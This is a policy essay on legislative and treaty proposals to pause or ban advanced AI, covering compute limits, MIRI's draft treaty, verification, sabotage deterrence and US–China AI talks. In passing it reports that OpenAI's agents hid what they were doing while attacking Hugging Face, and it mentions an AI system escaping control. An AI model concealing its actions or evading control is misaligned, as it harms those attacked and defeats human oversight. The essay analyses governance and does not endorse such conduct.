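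Penalties have to be large to matter to companies of this size. According to the legislation tracker Congress Docket, Senate bill S. 2938 would set up a federal testing programme and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay the minimum fine with about half a percent of its revenue.

### The Sanders ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on less capable systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

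A company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Prison addresses the main weakness of liability, because even executives too rich to care about losing their shares can't pass a prison sentence on to someone else.

The bill's definitions cover more than its name implies. Its summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By most definitions, that is AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. OpenAI's agents hid what they were doing when they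 attacked Hugging Face, so a court might decide that the ban already covers them.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but it would stop companies from training new models well below today's frontier. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed, which might take years. The Senate took three years to confirm the first director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

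The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

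The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It expires when that Congress ends in early January 2027. The Democrats' victory in the midterms improves its chances if Sanders and Casar introduce it again, but Trump could still veto it. The week the bill was unveiled, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Earlier in September, all the G20 members, including China and the United States, had endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators for AI, Forkast reports.

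### Specialised AI as a substitute

Any of these laws would be easier to pass and keep if people could get most of what they want from AGI without building it. Aguirre argues that humanity could get nearly all the benefits from systems within his limits and from designs that are safer and easier to understand. Governments could fund such tools, as the Genesis Mission already does for fusion and enzyme design.

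General systems have a large cost advantage, however. *Keep the Future Human* itself explains that they appeal to companies because a company can try every sector at once instead of choosing one. If a general system costs $20 billion to train and serves a hundred occupations, while a specialised tool for each occupation costs $1 billion, the general system costs a fifth as much. It can also handle work that crosses fields and problems too rare to justify the cost of a separate tool.

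The specialised AI that Aguirre proposes as a substitute would also disappoint investors who are paying for AI that can replace workers. It might therefore satisfy patients and scientists without removing the commercial motive to build AGI. It is more promising as a supplement to a cap, because it would reduce what the public gives up, than as something companies would choose on their own.

### What opponents fear

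The most serious objection to slowing AI is that it would delay cures. People will certainly die of disease during a delay, whereas a catastrophe may never happen. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. In his September essay, he mentions surviving an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. A regulator may also refuse things it should allow, as ethics boards did with challenge trials.

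The benefits lost would depend on the law. A required 60-day wait before a model is used to help build its successor would let doctors and biologists keep using existing models, but a pause on training models with more than 10^25 operations could delay useful medical systems for years. The effect on economic growth would also depend on the law. AI has added little to American productivity so far, so most of the growth that a strict law would prevent is in the future, and estimates of it differ enormously.

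Opponents also warn that rules protect big companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after Europe's privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Amodei's principles avoid much of this by exempting companies that are not near the frontier, but they would still make it harder for a newcomer to get there. Requiring a charter from a federal department would make it harder still. A cap on compute might instead help smaller companies catch up, because the leaders would not be allowed to pull ahead.

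Some developers might move abroad. They could relocate their researchers quickly but not their data centres, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's known AI supercomputing power. The US government also controls exports of the chips that new data centres would need, and could apply its rules to anyone who sells to American customers. These advantages would shrink if other countries built their own chips and data centres to attract the developers.

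None of that would stop a Chinese developer, which already has its own country, engineers and customers. Amodei says democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three chip bills alongside his safety rules. If America's lead is 6 to 12 months, a short wait between models might fit within it, as long as companies didn't have to repeat it too often. A pause that lasted until a new department was fully staffed probably wouldn't fit. Casar says some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would tell the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would begin at once.

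## Agreements between countries to stop or slow down

An agreement that also bound China would answer the main objection to an American pause, but signing it would not remove either side's reason to cheat. In one example from the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two careful countries each have an expected payoff of 70. If one hurries while the other stays careful, its expected payoff is 77, so it gains 7 by breaking a promise to be careful.

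Inspections and penalties can cancel that gain. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the other countries then impose a loss of F, cheating doesn't pay when

d × F > 7

If inspectors would catch half of all cheats, a penalty above 14 is enough to deter cheating. If they would catch only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 70, which is all the country could have hoped to gain by being careful. It is hard to threaten the United States or China with a loss that large, so a treaty between them depends heavily on good inspections. The parties can also make cheating less tempting by promising the loser a share of the winner's gains.

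### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains 15 articles, with notes on the precedent for each. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, where each would have a veto.

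Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the working limits apply to computation:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and only listed methods are allowed |
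| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute limit in Sanders's bill, or about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, and officials could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The treaty would therefore take little from today's customers, but investors would lose much more.

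Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. MIRI chose 16 because a cluster that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

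The countries would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras and power meters, or rerun some of the work that the operator had declared. They could also require slow connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow connections would prevent training but still let finished models run. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

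The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this monitoring plausible. Whistleblowers would get asylum.

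Punishment would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable.

The rules on surprise inspections look too weak for a treaty between rivals. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the executive council, so either China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. MIRI expects both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and blocking an inspection would be suspicious.

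MIRI concedes that in mid-2025 the United States and China were "not sufficiently concerned" about superintelligence to agree to a halt. It suggests starting with less demanding steps, such as a joint declaration and a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals.

### Better algorithms, small clusters and hidden sites

MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which nobody would monitor, would achieve what takes 10^24 today. If the research restrictions cut the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the same reduction would take 11 years, and at a factor of 1.1 it would take 48. How long the treaty could work therefore depends mostly on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to check. A large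 secret programme would probably attract attention, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

AI that does research makes these agreements harder to enforce. When MIRI wrote its draft agreement, it wasn't clear to MIRI that existing models could do enough research to matter, so inspectors would mainly have had to distinguish training from ordinary use. In November 2026, METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would also have to restrict what people ask existing models to do, or require the most capable ones to be withdrawn. MIRI had warned that waiting would have this effect.

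A developer could also spread its training over many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and if they worked together as efficiently as a single machine, they would reach the forbidden 10^24 operations in about a week. The treaty would prohibit this, but inspectors would have to detect it. Slow connections between sites currently hinder such training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) pessimistically assume that engineers will solve this problem, so inspections would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

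Larger secret data centres are easier to find. MIRI thinks one with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

With the same assumptions about speed that MIRI uses for 16 chips, a thousand chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is 30 times the limit and somewhat more than GPT-4's training required. But a secret project of this size would be far smaller than the data centres that now train frontier models. The treaty could probably stop the companies closest to superintelligence, but it would be much less reliable against a patient government with a small hidden site and steadily improving algorithms.

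### What inspectors can verify

Harack and colleagues judged several kinds of agreement by whether countries could verify them now, and whether they could after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Now | After five years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI's risks, or share chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
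| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

MIRI's central provision is a limit on training, which is a rule about what data centres compute, so by this assessment countries could not yet verify it. The obstacle is that a government may have to reveal military or commercial secrets to prove it is complying.

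Harack and colleagues describe a way around this. Suppose a company wants to prove that a training run followed the rules. Hardware in its data centre makes short digital fingerprints of the code and data during the run. The company later sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, check whether the run was legal and report only the result, so neither government sees the code.

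Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints. Designers could add better ones, but new chips take years to spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival would have to trust that Nvidia or Huawei had not hidden something inside. Separate devices attached to the network could be much simpler, so older factories could make them while both sides watched. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months. They don't know how much it would cost to install such devices everywhere, or how well the existing chip features would resist the best state hackers.

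The five-year estimate is an expert judgement about a system that nobody has built at scale, and it assumes that governments want the system to work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods, including sensors on the chips, and combines them into six layers, so no single device has to be perfect. A country that cheated might have to defeat several layers at once.

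A treaty could start sooner if governments accepted more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspection can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's treaty could take effect within months because foreign inspectors would work inside the data centres, and chips they couldn't check would be switched off. Both governments would find that far harder to accept than a sealed device on a cable, so spending money on verification technology now could make a later agreement easier to sign.

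### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is the usual precedent for rivals agreeing to limit something they both want. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that governments had to build many tools to control nuclear arms. Better ways of checking missiles made new agreements possible late in the Cold War, including the 1987 treaty that banned most intermediate-range missiles.

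| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to count | Missile silos, bombers, submarines | Large data centres, new chips from known factories |
| Open to inspection | Bases, factories, uranium plants | Data centres, if inspectors can learn what the chips compute |
| Easy to hide | Warheads in storage, weapons designs | Small clusters, copied models, better algorithms |

Large-scale nuclear monitoring shows that countries will let foreigners into sensitive places. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

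AI chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. But unlike missiles, which have one use, the same chips can switch within a day from training a forbidden model to answering customers' questions. A finished model is also a file that a spy or employee can copy.

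Nuclear treaties could work despite some cheating. If the Soviet Union had hidden 100 extra warheads, it would have exceeded its limit by less than 2%, and the United States could still have retaliated. But a single hidden superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so AI inspections might need to be stricter than nuclear ones, even if they can use similar methods.

Another problem is that treaties can take years to negotiate. START I took nine, on and off. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall nearly 20,000-fold in that time, and any limit written at the start would be useless by the end. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

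Countries have sometimes limited a treaty to what they could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. A similar AI treaty could cover only the largest data centres at first. It would slow the companies and countries furthest ahead, though it would not prevent secret projects.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. If one country bids for AI dominance, the others can sabotage its effort, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing its data centres. A government that expects this gains little by racing. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

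This approach is attractive because it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. Both already have spies and hackers, and neither wants the other to dominate it. The approach also addresses the problem of a country that never signs an agreement.

But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure that one has happened. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the only evidence may be a large data centre and a rumour. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side misread the other's work and attacked, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be about 40%. Governments would also hide and protect their projects in response to the threat, which would make the evidence worse.

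Sabotage may also only delay a project, since engineers can repair a data centre and reload a saved copy of the model. If AI was improving itself quickly, the attackers might have only weeks to notice and act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to AGI, but they think carefully designed deterrence might help discourage racing.

Threats of sabotage are safer alongside a treaty than in place of one. MIRI's treaty also relies on these threats as a last resort, but a country that attacked would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the council would review the attack afterwards. More importantly, inspections would let governments find out that a suspicious building was harmless.

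### Sharing the gains

In the RAND example, the winner gets 100 and the country that comes second gets 40. If both sign a deal under which the winner gives the other 17.5, the winner ends up with 82.5 and the other with 57.5. Two careful countries can still expect 70 each, because each is equally likely to give or receive the transfer. But a country that hurries while the other is careful can now expect 70 instead of 77, so it gains nothing by hurrying. With any larger transfer, it would do worse by hurrying than by being careful.

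An agreement to share the benefits of AGI is appealing because neither side has to give up anything in advance. But if AGI gave the winner overwhelming power, nobody could force it to share, and a rival that foresaw this would keep racing. The promise to share is most believable when AGI brings wealth without military dominance, but losing the race is also less frightening in that case.

Sharing AI during its development would be more reliable than promising to share it at the end. Countries could give each other access to new models as they appeared, or build the most advanced systems in a joint project. Harack and colleagues consider joint projects verifiable today, because the partners can see what happens to the resources they contribute. They mention the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries put industries essential to war under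 common control in 1952. A joint AGI project would reduce the danger of a race without ending the pursuit of AGI. It would also require the United States to give China the technology that American chip export controls are meant to withhold.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a more limited form of sharing, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Similarly, only members of MIRI's coalition could keep buying and using AI chips.

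### Rewards and sanctions among peers

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies races in which no central authority enforces the rules. In the model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. A careful developer can punish a reckless one by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher. It can also reward another careful developer by helping it go faster.

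Researchers find that punishment can make recklessness unprofitable, but it can also hold back useful innovation when the danger is small enough that speed would have been better for everyone. In several scenarios, rewards encourage safety without this drawback.

Punishment among countries is also weak because each country would rather leave it to another. The country that imposes a sanction bears the burden, while everyone benefits. A treaty can help by fixing the penalty in advance and requiring all members to share the burden.

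The finding about rewards applies better to a race for useful products than to one for superintelligence. If the aim is to slow everyone down, helping careful developers go faster defeats the purpose. Governments could instead offer benefits such as lower tariffs or a security guarantee to countries that opened their data centres to inspection.

### The talks between the United States and China

Xi Jinping visited Washington in the last full week of September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

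Trump and Xi didn't quite agree on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, and the Chinese one refers throughout to AI. A treaty banning superintelligence would need both governments to define the term the same way.

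On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined US aims for the talks, saying he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries were due to take the dialogue further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on November 18 and 19. The day before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

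None of this commits either country to slowing down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The talks could still help. If one government warned the other that an AI system had escaped control, the warning might stop the other from mistaking the system's actions for an attack. Officials who have compared safety tests would also find it easier to agree on a limit later. MIRI recommends hotlines between the two governments as one early step. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on strategic weapons nine years later.

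### Abuse, duration and outsiders

A government that can locate every large cluster of chips, approve each training run and track researchers could use those powers against its critics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* admits this risk but argues that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might end up with unrivalled power. To reduce the risk of abuse, it proposes narrow legal powers, shared control and openness about how officials use those powers.

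That reply is convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the idea is incoherent would see intrusive monitoring with little benefit. The council is also harder to defend than the inspections, because two governments could decide what kinds of AI the rest of the world may build, and other members would have no vote unless those two admitted them.

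The treaty would have no end date. MIRI argues that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and that leaders could shorten a long halt if the work went well. But relaxing the limits would require both the United States and China to agree, so a country that liked the halt could keep it in place after the danger had passed. MIRI suggests conditions for ending it, such as several years of success in alignment research, but leaves the details open. A fixed term would be a reasonable compromise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members then extended it indefinitely.

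A third country could also take the lead while the United States and China held back. MIRI guesses that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. To prevent this, it proposes denying chips to anyone outside the agreement. The United States, China and their suppliers control so much of chipmaking that a newcomer would struggle to build a frontier data centre without them, at least until better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

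If a country outside the coalition went ahead anyway, the coalition would have to rely on sanctions or force. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to bomb data centres in Russia or India, which both have nuclear weapons, would be much less credible.
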